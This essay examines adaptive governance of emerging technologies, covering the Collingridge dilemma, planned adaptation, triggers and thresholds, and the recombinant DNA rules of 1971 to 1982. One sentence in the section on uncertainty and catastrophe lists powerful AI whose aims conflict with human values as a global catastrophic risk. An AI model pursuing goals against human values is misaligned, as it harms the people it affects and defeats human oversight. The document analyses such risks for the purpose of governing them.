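# Adaptive governance of emerging technologies under deep uncertainty and catastrophic risk

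## What adaptive governance is and the problem it answers

Adaptive governance means governing a technology with rules that people monitor and revise as they learn more about its risks and benefits. It responds to what later writers call the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can steer it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which way to steer. By the time the effects show, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

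*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example of the car. In 1908, changing the automobile's design or use would have been easy, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the drain on non-renewable resources. Decades later everyone could see the harms, but changing cars meant changing many other things that had come to depend on them. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help, because people who decide about a new technology do so in ignorance, meaning that they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can detect a mistake quickly and cheaply and it does little damage before someone corrects it.

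Croy objects to this advice because keeping a decision correctable costs money, and a developer who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody had the means to monitor air pollution from cars, or any reason to pay for them. Following the advice therefore requires at least rough predictions, which Collingridge had ruled out. Croy answers the objection by treating ignorance as a matter of degree. A forecaster in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the petrol car. The same objection applies to adaptive governance, since somebody has to decide in advance what to watch.

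The dilemma is also less disabling than it sounds. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Edward Parson reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concluded that industrial democracies had controlled many new technologies well. One reason is that new technologies often cause harm in ways scientists already understand. Chemists, for example, understand the exhaust of a new engine. Most of the contentious cases arose when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm in a product already in wide use, as Molina and Rowland did in the 1970s when they found that chlorofluorocarbons destroy stratospheric ozone. Parson therefore expects the novelty of the mechanism to predict trouble better than the novelty of the technology.

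A related difficulty is the pacing problem, which is that technologies change faster than legislatures, agencies and courts do. This leaves some activities under obsolete rules or no rules at all. The problem would remain even if everyone knew a technology's effects from the start, because governments would still have to enact a response. Parson again uses the example of cars. Governments allowed millions of dirty vehicles onto the roads before they began to clean them up. Parson adds that this counts as a success only if no sudden environmental collapse or irreversible change happens in the meantime.

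Adaptive governance is an attempt to live with both problems. Regulators act on what they know now, arrange to find out more, and then tighten, loosen or redraw the rule in the light of what they find. If they provide for the revision when they first make the rule, with data collection and a set occasion for review, the arrangement is called planned adaptation. (How indicators, triggers and reviews fit together is a matter of design.)

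### From ecosystems to technologies

The word "adaptive" came from ecology. In Holling and Sundstrom (2015), *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, the ecologist C. S. Holling recalls thinking of it on a flight home from a workshop in Venezuela. The term "adaptive management" first appeared in a 1978 book that he edited. The idea was that managers of forests or fisheries should treat each policy partly as an experiment, one that tests a guess about how the ecosystem works while also producing timber or fish. Holling's teams alternated between workshops, computer modelling and field research, and they intended monitoring to continue after a policy took effect.

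*Expect the Unexpected* (1979) is a summary of that book from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria where much of the work took place. One of its examples is the spraying of Canadian forests against the spruce budworm. The insecticide controlled the pest and saved jobs, but years of spraying left the forest more vulnerable to outbreaks, and the ways out were few and expensive. The summary describes a general pattern in which a large investment creates commitment to a programme, which then makes the programme very hard to change. This is the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, applied to an environmental programme instead of a technology, a year before Collingridge published it. It means that a protective rule can become hard to change, just as an industry can.

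Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) made the step from "management" to "governance" in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, a review of how people look after shared resources such as fisheries, forests and the atmosphere. They chose "governance" because it conveys how hard control is, how much uncertainty remains, and how much of the work is reconciling people with different values, interests and power. They argued that fixed rules tend to fail because they rely too heavily on current knowledge. They praised a 1994 United States regulation on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. Its negotiators settled for an interim agreement that included collecting new data and using it to reconsider the rule.

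The evidence from Dietz and colleagues applies only partly to new technologies. They listed conditions that make a commons easier to govern: monitoring is cheap, technology and economic conditions change at a moderate rate, users know and trust one another, outsiders are easy to exclude, and users support enforcement. They acknowledge that few settings meet all these conditions. A fast-moving technology with developers in many countries may meet hardly any. They were most confident about small, local systems, where researchers can study long records of success and failure.

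Specialists in risk regulation took up the idea a few years later. In 2008 seventeen participants from five countries met in Edinburgh to discuss synthetic biology, nanotechnology and similar fields. The report of the meeting, Petersen (2008), *Dealing with Uncertain Technological Risks*, is subtitled "Towards a more adaptive regulation of technological risks". Petersen and two colleagues at MIT then surveyed American health, safety and environmental rules. The resulting paper, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, defined "planned adaptation" as a programme both revising its rules when relevant new knowledge appears and taking steps to produce that knowledge. It found five such programmes, in areas that include air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety, and concluded that planned adaptation is rare. The International Risk Governance Council quoted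 the definition in *A short introduction to Planned Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2015). Its conference on the subject in January 2016, summarised in *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), had sessions on autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

The terminology is less settled in writing on global catastrophic risk (GCR). In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) write that "Responding to GCR requires adaptive governance". They trace the term to Ostrom's work on shared resources and suggest treating safety as one. But they mainly mean responding to an unfolding disaster, with many groups trying solutions and copying the ones that work, which is quite different from a regulator revising a rule. They think central control may be better for severe risks that the world must avoid under all circumstances.

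Parson describes the regulator's version of adaptive governance without using the term. Parson argues that if governments must act on dangerous technologies before they understand them, they will sometimes control too much, so officials must be able to tighten, loosen or change the scope of the controls later. "Radical optionality", a proposal to build the capacity to regulate before writing restrictive rules, is also a form of adaptive governance under another name.

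### Uncertainty and catastrophe

In everyday speech, a risk is any chance of harm, but analysts often use the word only for cases where the odds are known. A motor insurer faces risk in this narrower sense because past records show fairly well how many drivers will crash next year, though not which ones. Deep uncertainty means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or even the possible outcomes.

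The first experiments with recombinant DNA, in the early 1970s, are an example. Biologists had begun splicing genes from one organism into another. Some relevant experts saw a real danger that a modified organism would escape and spread catastrophically, while others disputed it. There were no records of past releases from which to estimate the probability, and comparisons with better-known processes gave, in Parson's judgement, at best a very weak upper limit. Researchers paused the work, assessed it and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, though Parson does not say whether this was because of good risk management or luck.

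Not everyone accepts a sharp line between the two situations. A Bayesian, who treats a probability as a degree of belief, can put a number on almost anything, including the risk from an escaped microbe. At the Edinburgh meeting, one participant warned against applying statistical concepts where they do not belong, but Petersen records that others did not share this worry. For rule-makers, the practical difference is how long an estimate is likely to hold. Another year of data will shift the insurer's estimate a little, whereas one experiment could have changed the estimate for recombinant DNA by orders of magnitude.

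A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm to a large part of humanity. Yang and Sandberg's examples include nuclear war, pandemics, climate disasters that cause large-scale agricultural failure, and powerful artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with human values. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Every existential risk is a global catastrophic risk, but a war that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion, for which Parson cites about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected later deaths from cancer, falls well short of either.

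A technology has low current risk if it is unlikely to cause serious harm in its present state. When Parson was writing, companies had begun to sell gene-editing kits to hobbyists for about $200. The kits could do little, but enthusiasts looked forward to thousands of amateurs designing microbes at home. The current risk was low and the future risk was unknown. This combination makes the choice of approach contentious, more than any danger already visible does. Collingridge's advice to choose correctable decisions also assumes that mistakes are small, but trial and error is impossible with an existential risk.

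### How it differs from other approaches

Under a strong precautionary approach, a government restricts an activity until somebody shows it to be safe. Evidence can change the rule, as it can under adaptive governance, but the two approaches differ in where they start and how much evidence they produce. Strong precaution always starts with a restriction, and if the effects of a technology only show in use, as Collingridge held, a ban also cuts off much of the evidence that could justify lifting it. An adaptive regulator may start strict or lenient, depending on the stakes. Dietz and colleagues recommend systems that guard against improbable disasters and also allow for change, and they accept that such systems may do worse in the short run.

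Some critics think precaution also does damage when it comes too early. A participant in Edinburgh complained that debate about a new field now begins with speculation over basic science, years before anyone has credible knowledge of the products, and that this puts too much weight on precaution. Others agreed that hardly anyone takes a position between promoting a technology and predicting disaster. They thought this makes it hard for governments to take the lead when solid evidence of harm does emerge, as it did for some nanoparticles.

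Anticipatory governance means predicting where a technology will go and preparing, or making rules, ahead of it. Its record of prediction is mixed. Petersen reports the view that experts could have foreseen Chernobyl but that nobody guessed the accident at Three Mile Island, and that early specialists in genetic modification did not regard plants as an issue. Genus and Stirling point out that many advocates of anticipation want to explore a range of possible futures without making a forecast. This approach complements adaptive rules because exploring possible futures helps a regulator choose what to monitor. Anticipatory governance conflicts with adaptive governance when it produces a rule whose merit depends on one forecast being right.

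Soft law means guidelines, standards and codes without legal force. The term describes a kind of instrument, whether its drafters revise it every year or never. Soft law is fast, which helps with the pacing problem, but firms may not comply. Dietz and colleagues found that voluntary schemes seem to work when firms that join early gain an advantage over laggards and when other measures create incentives to comply. An adaptive system can use soft law, but a code that only careful developers follow will do little if the risk comes from the least careful one.

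Leaving matters to the market also involves learning, since firms drop products that fail or that customers dislike. But according to Parson, the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and shared, so the people who profit have little reason to look for the harms. With market instruments such as tradable permits, by contrast, a regulator can revise the number of permits as knowledge grows. Tradable permits for sulphur dioxide cut acid rain in the United States at low cost.

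### Two hard cases

If a new government repeals its predecessor's limits on a technology only because the incoming ministers dislike regulation, the change is not adaptive governance. It meets neither part of McCray and colleagues' definition, because no new knowledge prompted the revision and nobody took steps to produce any. An election does supply knowledge about what people value, which Dietz and colleagues count among the things a decision maker needs to know. That is a good reason to think the repeal is legitimate, but if it also made the repeal adaptive, every repeal after an election would qualify and the term would lose its meaning. A harder case is a new government that acts on findings its predecessor had ignored. This change counts as adaptive because the findings were the reason for it and the election only provided the occasion. A rough test is whether the same findings would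 have supported the same change whoever held office.

A fixed rule may include a clause that requires a review after five years. If nobody collects data and no review takes place, the rule is close to planned adaptation on paper but remains fixed in practice. It is arguably worse than an openly permanent rule, because some legislators may have voted for it on the strength of the promised review. Similar failures are familiar from ecology. Holling and Sundstrom write that scientists in the Florida Everglades understood the system well and had planned experiments to test what they did not know. But four levels of government were involved and no leader lasted long enough to see the plan through, so the experiments lapsed and the project became locked into a hugely expensive restoration. Holling and Sundstrom observe that people can always launch monitoring but find it difficult to sustain.

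Whether governance is adaptive depends on the link between knowledge and the rule, and has little to do with how much the rule changes. A regulator who reviews the data on time and leaves the rule unchanged has governed adaptively. So has one who rewrites a rule in response to an unexpected discovery, although the adaptation is unplanned if no review was provided for in advance.

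## How an adaptive rule works

Rulemakers state an aim, write a first version of the adaptive rule, choose indicators to watch, set the levels at which they will act, and prepare the actions. They then collect data, review it, and tighten, relax or keep the rule before the cycle starts again. London's flood plan is a good example because its thresholds are explicit and a ten-year review has already changed it. Valente and Pinho (2025), in *Adaptive Planning Approaches for Coastal Climate Adaptation*, report that the UK's Environment Agency began the project in 2002 and issued a plan in 2012 that runs to 2100. Seas rise much more slowly than most technologies develop, which matters a great deal for the timing of triggers.

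### The cycle, step by step

An aim is useful only if data could show that the rule is failing to meet it. The planners for London chose to protect the city against a flood that they expect once in 10,000 years. If a government aimed instead at "responsible innovation", a later reviewer could declare success whatever had happened. At the IRGC conference in 2016, Anne Glover, a former chief scientific adviser to the president of the European Commission, urged officials to define at the outset how they will measure a policy's results.

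The first version of the rule has to work with present knowledge and withstand foreseeable failures. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes mitigating actions, which reduce likely harms, from hedging actions, which spread or reduce uncertain ones. For example, requiring a factory to fit chimney filters is mitigation, while requiring it to insure against an explosion is hedging.

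Planners often call indicators "signposts". One way to find them is to list the assumptions behind the rule. If a regulator exempts small laboratories because they can't afford the dangerous equipment, the price of that equipment is an indicator. Regulators also need to watch for harm that the rule itself causes. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2020) gives the example of car airbags, which were saving adults but killing children. The remedy was to make children sit in the back and to develop airbags that adjust to the occupant. Nobody would have thought of these changes if they had counted only the effects on adults.

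A trigger is a level of an indicator, or an event, at which a review or a prepared measure begins. It should come before the existing measure stops working, a point that Haasnoot and colleagues call an "adaptation tipping point". The London planners therefore set the decision point for each new measure early enough to leave time to plan and build it, and they move the decision point if the water rises faster or slower than they expected. If a trigger is too low, people act needlessly, and if it is too high, they act too late or not at all. Raso and colleagues, in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, choose triggers by trading off these two errors statistically. Where a missed action could mean catastrophe, it makes sense to accept many false alarms, provided that responding to an alarm takes little money or effort.

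The responses should be ready before anyone needs them. In one of the original options for London, a rise of 0.2 metres calls for raising small defences, 0.6 metres for turning the gates of the Thames Barrier beyond their usual closed position, and 0.9 metres for improving the barrier itself. Haasnoot and colleagues also allow for defending the plan without changing it, taking advantage of an unexpected opportunity, and restarting the analysis because its main assumptions have failed. Drafters can easily leave out the last of these because it requires them to say in advance what would prove them wrong.

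Data collection works best when people can compare different versions of a rule. "Variation is the key to agency learning", according to *Learning from Regulatory Experience*, a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure. If one state adopts a rule two years before its neighbour, officials can estimate the rule's effect better by comparing the two states than by comparing one state's figures before and after. This works for local harms, such as crashes or polluted wells. When a danger crosses borders, the state with the loosest rule exposes everybody, and the harm from the experiment may outweigh the value of what officials learn.

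In the review, officials compare the data with the aim. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, distinguish three goals for a review, which are to check that a rule is still relevant, to improve it, and to learn about regulation more generally. Every American president since the 1970s has called for reviews of old rules, but progress has been slow, partly, they argue, because the institutions conducting them do not suit the goals. Reviews can also become a formality. *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning* (2025), which draws on more than 25 years of experience in conservation, describes a shift from reflecting on why actions had their effects to quickly assessing performance, and attributes it to a growing culture of compliance.

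In the final step, somebody makes a decision. The ten-year review of the London plan replaced the original options and their timing, and the agency expects to choose an end-of-century option around 2040. The planners had also started from an extreme rise of 4.2 metres by 2100, but later lowered the top of the extreme range to 2.7 metres. A good rule should be able to use evidence that the worst case is less severe than first assumed.

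### Principles that follow from the cycle

The first step should be reversible, as Collingridge advised. Haasnoot and colleagues give a Dutch example. As the sea rises, the Netherlands can let the level of the IJsselmeer, its largest lake, rise too and build up the dikes, or it can hold the lake down with very large pumps. Choosing the pumps for flood protection would rule out raising the lake to store extra fresh water for droughts. Repealing a rule also does not undo what people did while it was in force. A ministry can quickly withdraw permission to release a modified organism, but it cannot recall organisms already released. Restrictions can have irreversible effects as well, since a long ban can scatter a field's researchers.

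A measure should be strict in proportion to the evidence and the size of the possible harm. Weak evidence is usually enough to justify a duty to report, while a ban on something useful needs either much stronger evidence or a much worse possible outcome. Measures that rest on weak evidence should also be provisional. Wiener points out in *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* (2017) that the European Commission's statement on the precautionary principle and the French constitution both call for this.

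Regulators have to be able to loosen an adaptive rule as well as tighten it. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the IRGC conference the example of cast metal parts. When casting was poorly understood, regulators required extra metal in each part to allow for the uncertainty. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement is still there, and Morgan feared that regulators would do the same with 3-D printed metal. Kenneth Oye of MIT added that firms expect revisions only to make rules stricter, while regulators worry that admitting a rule can change will increase the demand for deregulation. Both therefore have a reason to resist revision, and firms also have a reason to keep quiet about data that might be used against them.

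Some body also needs both the power and the duty to revise the rule. If a monitoring office finds that a trigger has been reached but only the legislature can change the rule, the rule may go unrevised for years. Naming the responsible body in the original rule helps, although legal obstacles can still delay the revision.

### Planned or unplanned, automatic or discretionary

Much adaptation is unplanned. Something goes wrong, and a government changes a rule that had no provision for change. The Netherlands strengthened its sea defences after the flood of 1953 and made further unplanned changes for decades, until it introduced planned adaptation for the design and testing of its flood defences in the mid-1990s. Unplanned adaptation takes no resources until it is needed, and it can deal with problems that the rule's drafters did not foresee. But it usually depends on a crisis. In Oye's review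 of past cases at the IRGC conference, some crises led to well-designed adaptive systems, but after others governments made piecemeal changes, took too long or failed to learn. Oye cites NASA's failure to reform after the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986 as one cautionary tale.

In *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, Bennear and Wiener distinguish two planned forms of adaptive regulation. The regulator must act again to change the rule in "planned" adaptive regulation, while in the "intrinsic" form the rule adjusts without further action by the regulator. "Discretionary" and "automatic" are plainer names, because both forms are planned in advance.

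American air quality standards are an example of a discretionary adaptive rule. The Environmental Protection Agency must review them every five years, and the limits for ozone, fine particles, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides have changed the most. An example of an automatic rule is the permit reserve in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market among states in the north-eastern United States. When the price of a permit reaches a preset level, extra permits go on sale without a hearing.

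Bennear and Wiener compare the types by speed and by how broadly they can adapt. An automatic adjustment is fast, firms can predict it, and lobbyists have no new decision to delay. But it responds only to the quantity that the drafters picked, even if that quantity stops indicating what they thought it did. A reserve of permits would react to a high price in the same way whether the cause was a cold winter or a trader hoarding permits. A discretionary review can consider any kind of evidence, including the unexpected, but it is slower, and officials can postpone it or give in to pressure. A hybrid could impose an interim limit automatically, then give a regulator six months to confirm, change or lift it.

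To choose between them, Bennear and Wiener ask whether the balance of benefits and costs is likely to change considerably. If not, a fixed rule will do. If so, they ask whether regulators already have enough data to set the thresholds that an automatic rule requires, and consider the politics of making changes later. Because AI systems and their effects may change in unexpected ways, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) favors discretion, through open-ended standards that do not specify which information must trigger action.

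This is a good argument if the regulator is willing to act on ambiguous evidence. If the regulator is likely to hesitate, a crude but reliable trigger may protect people better than a subtle standard that nobody enforces. A regulator can use both approaches, with automatic measures for the dangers people can specify and discretion for everything else.

### The tools

The most common tool is the periodic review. For each air quality standard, for example, the agency's staff review the relevant scientific literature, and an independent scientific committee then examines their work. Morgan considered this perhaps the best example of a mandatory review, but said that even here the effort to produce new research is often the weaker part. Germany's Renewable Energy Act of 2012 likewise requires monitoring, evaluation and revision every four years, according to *Conceptual framework for increasing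 legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance*.

*The International Risk Governance Council* (2025), a retrospective on the council's first twenty years, points out that the right interval between reviews depends on how fast things change and how burdensome reviews are. The burdens include instability for firms that have invested on the basis of the existing rule. But a long interval can make a review almost pointless. If a dangerous capability doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold between reviews five years apart.

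A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. American legislators have used sunsets for tax breaks on wind and solar power. The clause forces a decision and stops old rules from piling up. But if a rule guards against catastrophe, a deadlocked legislature would let the protection lapse without anyone having judged that this was safe. Drafters can avoid this by putting the sunset on the permission instead of the protection. For example, a licence to run a hazardous experiment could expire after two years, so that inaction would stop the experiment.

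Conditional or "if-then" rules specify a condition and what must happen when it is met. For instance, if a vaccine causes more than a certain number of serious reactions, clinics must stop using it until a review is complete. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends AI review processes that depend on thresholds of risk and capability, and some AI companies have made if-then commitments. These rules are attractive because people agree on the response before they know whom it will hurt. But somebody has to measure the condition, and a firm near the threshold has an incentive to dispute the measurement or stay just below it. Morgan suggested appointing "red teams" to look for ways to game a rule before it takes effect, while it is still easy to change.

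Under a staged licence, a developer may first serve a small group and can expand as evidence comes in. The European Medicines Agency has tried this with drugs. Patients who stand to benefit most get early, conditional access, their results add to the evidence, and the agency can change the label or the licence later. The default is cautious because the next stage does not open without new evidence. But delay can also cause harm. Bennear and Wiener illustrate staged licensing with a graph of cumulative road deaths, adapted from Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It compares a world without autonomous vehicles with worlds in which they drive worse than the average person, better, or almost perfectly. If the vehicles drive better than people, more people die on the roads when their introduction is delayed.

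Staging also assumes that a small trial can cause only a small harm. This is roughly true of a drug given to 500 patients, but an organism that can spread by itself may expose everyone in the first stage.

### Choosing a first rule without agreed probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, officials cannot calculate which rule has the best expected result because they do not agree on the probabilities. They can instead use robust decision making to look for a rule that does acceptably well across most simulated futures, even if another rule would do better in any particular one. An analyst runs a candidate rule through a large number of these futures, looks for what the failures have in common, changes the rule to deal with them, and runs it again.

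One common measure is regret, the difference between how a rule performs in a given future and how the best available rule would have performed there. Suppose a government is considering three rules for a new technology. The table gives invented total costs, including harm and the burden of regulation.

| Rule | Benign future | Middling future | Severe future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
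| No rule | 0 | 30 | 200 | 150 |
| Strict licence from the start | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Reporting now, licence at a trigger | 10 | 25 | 70 | 20 |

In the severe future the strict licence is best, at a cost of 50, and having no rule brings a regret of 150. In the benign future having no rule is best, and the strict licence brings a regret of 40. Reporting with a trigger has the smallest worst regret, and the government can see this without deciding how likely each future is. But if the trigger brought in the licence so late that this option cost more than 90 in the severe future, its largest regret would exceed 40 and the strict licence would be the better choice.

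The method also depends on which futures the analyst includes. Without the severe future, having no rule would look excellent, because its largest regret would be only 5. Adding an implausibly severe future could justify almost any restriction. The method therefore partly replaces the disagreement about probabilities with one about which futures to include, which is often easier to argue about openly.

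Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, the method of Haasnoot and colleagues, also covers the order and timing of actions. Planners define success, describe a range of futures, and find out where present policy would fall short. They list possible actions and estimate each one's "sell-by date", when it would stop being good enough. Then they join the actions into sequences, or pathways, choose a few preferred ones, and add signposts and triggers. The finished plan sets out what to do now, including what is needed to keep later options open, and what can wait.

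They draw the pathways like a metro map. In their example, present policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every future. Action B would work for only about five years. Action C would work for the whole century except in one future, scenario X. If C is much cheaper than A and D, starting with C and watching for signs of scenario X may be sensible. The analysis therefore determines the signpost, which is whatever would distinguish X from the other futures early enough to switch.

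In the futures considered for the Rhine delta, sea-level rise by 2100 ranged from 35 to 85 centimetres, and population from 12 million to 24 million. Present policy looked likely to last about 30 years, and improvements to the existing system would add about ten. Planners needed only rough dates, so they could use these estimates without agreeing on which future was likely. The London planners drew their original map against the water level instead of the calendar, so that a change in the forecast would alter the timing of measures but not their order. A technology regulator could do the same by tying each measure to a capability or a price.

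Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) reviewed 238 papers, 167 of them with a case study, in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*. They found that the approach is moving from theory into practice, but they also cite a study that found some evidence of pathways-like planning in only 8 of 61 coastal regions. Most of the studies cover water, coasts and farming, and biotechnology and AI are absent from the review's table of policy domains. It is harder to say whether the plans lead to better results, because a fair test would need a competing plan running in parallel, which is impossible on a single river like the Thames.

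A more basic difficulty in applying the methods to new technologies is that analysts may not have a suitable model. Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel (2013) describe a fast, simple model, which analysts can run many times, as a key tool for finding the situations in which a plan would fail. Hydrologists have such models, but for a technology whose mechanism of harm is unknown, the analyst may have to invent one, and the results will be only as reliable as that model.

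### How early a trigger has to be

Suppose that an indicator of danger doubles every 6 months and that harm begins when it reaches 100. Suppose also that it takes a government 18 months to detect a problem, decide what to do and enforce the decision. Eighteen months is three doublings, so the trigger must be 100 divided by 8, or 12.5. If detecting, deciding and enforcing take 36 months, there are six doublings, and the trigger must be 100 divided by 64, or about 1.6. In general,

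$$T = H \times 2^{-L/d}$$

where $T$ is the trigger, $H$ is the level at which harm begins, $L$ is the lead time and $d$ is the doubling time. A government that needed 36 months but waited until 12.5 would see harm begin halfway through its preparations. By the time enforcement started, the indicator would be at 800.

Slower institutions must therefore act on weaker evidence, even though demanding strong evidence is often what makes them slow. At 12.5 there may be some accidents to cite, but at 1.6 there may be only a trend line, and opponents of the measure can accurately say that the technology has not hurt anyone. The forecast is also less reliable at 1.6, because it assumes the trend will continue for six doublings instead of three.

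Mistakes about the speed of growth matter a lot. If the doubling time were 4 months, a government with an 18-month lead time and a trigger of 12.5 would reach the harmful level after a year, six months before it was ready. To be ready in time, it would need a trigger of about 4.4. Mistakes about the harmful level matter less. If harm began at 50 instead of 100, the government would have six months less to prepare.

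A government can also shorten the lead time. Suppose the 36 months consist of 6 for detection, 18 for the decision and 12 for enforcement. If the legislature settles the response in advance, the lead time falls to 18 months and the trigger can rise from 1.6 to 12.5, provided officials actually use the prepared response when the time comes. A government could also set two triggers, taking inexpensive, reversible steps at 1.6, such as improving monitoring and drafting the rule, and imposing restrictions at 12.5. The preparation at the lower trigger then has to bring the remaining lead time down to 18 months.

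All of this assumes the indicator climbs steadily. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* warns policymakers to allow for abrupt changes in a system's behaviour, which can spread quickly to other systems. If an indicator could jump from 1 to 100 between two measurements, no trigger above 1 would give warning, so the first version of the rule would have to include whatever protection people need.

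## Whether monitoring reduces uncertainty

Indicators, triggers and reviews are useful only if the people monitoring a technology learn more about how dangerous it is. Their estimates of the danger may instead stay as far apart as before, or converge on a wrong answer. A wrong consensus is worse for a regulator, because nobody can tell at the time that it is wrong.

The best evidence that monitoring reduces uncertainty comes from recombinant DNA research. Within about eight years, most of the experts who had called for a halt came to think the work was safe, and the rules were then relaxed.

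### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982

The worry about recombinant DNA began with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. He wanted to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and a graduate student in the laboratory hoped to grow the virus's genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether an escaped bacterium carrying a tumour virus could spread cancer.

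In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists universally observed this voluntary moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched their guess at each experiment's risk. Berg and Singer, who helped lead the process, admit that they had few data to go on.

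The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, describes them in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. They set four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, P3 required air to flow inwards through the whole laboratory, and at P4 scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant using K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 and EK3 meant using versions of K-12 that were very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, for example because sunlight and bile killed them. The guidelines assigned levels of both kinds to each type of experiment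 they allowed and prohibited some experiments.

In June 1977, specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that E. coli K-12 is harmless and that inserting foreign DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. In a deliberately pessimistic test, NIH scientists put the genes of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice. The mice did not catch the virus. By 1983, Talbot reports, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard. Biologists also found that genes move between species in nature, which made the experiments look less novel than they had in 1974.

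Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, gives the dates on which NIH relaxed the rules.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, exemption for some, and a procedure for further revisions |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for much of the work with K-12, and less reporting to NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with further host organisms |
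| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler guidelines, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

About 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so the July 1981 exemption freed most of the field from the rules. The National Academies later estimated that nearly 90 per cent of experiments were exempt.

### Evidence, lobbying and habit

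The timing of the revision fits the evidence less well than this account suggests. Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the rules clearly needed revision. The revision took two and a half years, because the guidelines contained no procedure for changing them and every proposal went through hearings, environmental assessments and a government department. Opponents also sued in May 1977 to stop one of the risk experiments, and lost in March 1978.

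Some of the decisive knowledge was not new either. Fredrickson concedes that the molecular biologists who drew up the rules had not consulted enough experts on infection, who understood better how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Consulting more of them could have reduced part of the uncertainty in 1975 without any monitoring. NIH also did not propose a plan for its formal risk assessment programme until April 1979, four months after the first large relaxation of the rules.

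Politics influenced the research itself. The historian Susan Wright studied the transcript of a meeting where scientists discussed how to test the risks, and the magazine Grist quotes from it. One participant said that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would lead "politically in the wrong direction". Another called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also says that some test animals did develop tumours. Testing a weakened strain can still provide evidence about that strain, which most laboratories were using, but it provides poor evidence about more dangerous organisms.

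Scientists also lobbied hard, mainly against legislation. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in the 1977–78 session. Scientific organisations appealed against them, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. NIH therefore kept control of the rules and could change them every few months once it had a procedure. The exemption for K-12 followed a letter from representatives of the biosafety committees at research institutions, whose colleagues had to follow the rules.

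*Splicing Life* (1982), a report by a federal ethics commission, found that nobody had definitive proof that recombinant DNA research was dangerous or that it was safe, so decisions depended on which side had to prove its case. In 1975, researchers had to show that their work was safe. By 1982, according to the report, the burden had shifted to those who thought the research dangerous, after years of uneventful work had made it seem normal.

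The advisory committee did not always give researchers what they asked for. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory. The decision was not purely scientific, since some members feared that states and towns would bring in stricter rules if the federal government withdrew. The committee first relaxed the rules for K-12, which had the best safety evidence but was also the organism most researchers wanted to use, so both the evidence and pressure from researchers favored the change.

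On balance, the evidence justified exempting K-12, but politics did more than the evidence did to determine when it happened. For the riskier experiments, the changed presumption probably mattered more than any finding. The US Office of Technology Assessment made a similar distinction, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*. It judged the early fears largely unfounded but did not think the techniques "totally without risk", and it wanted to keep strict controls on work with pathogens.

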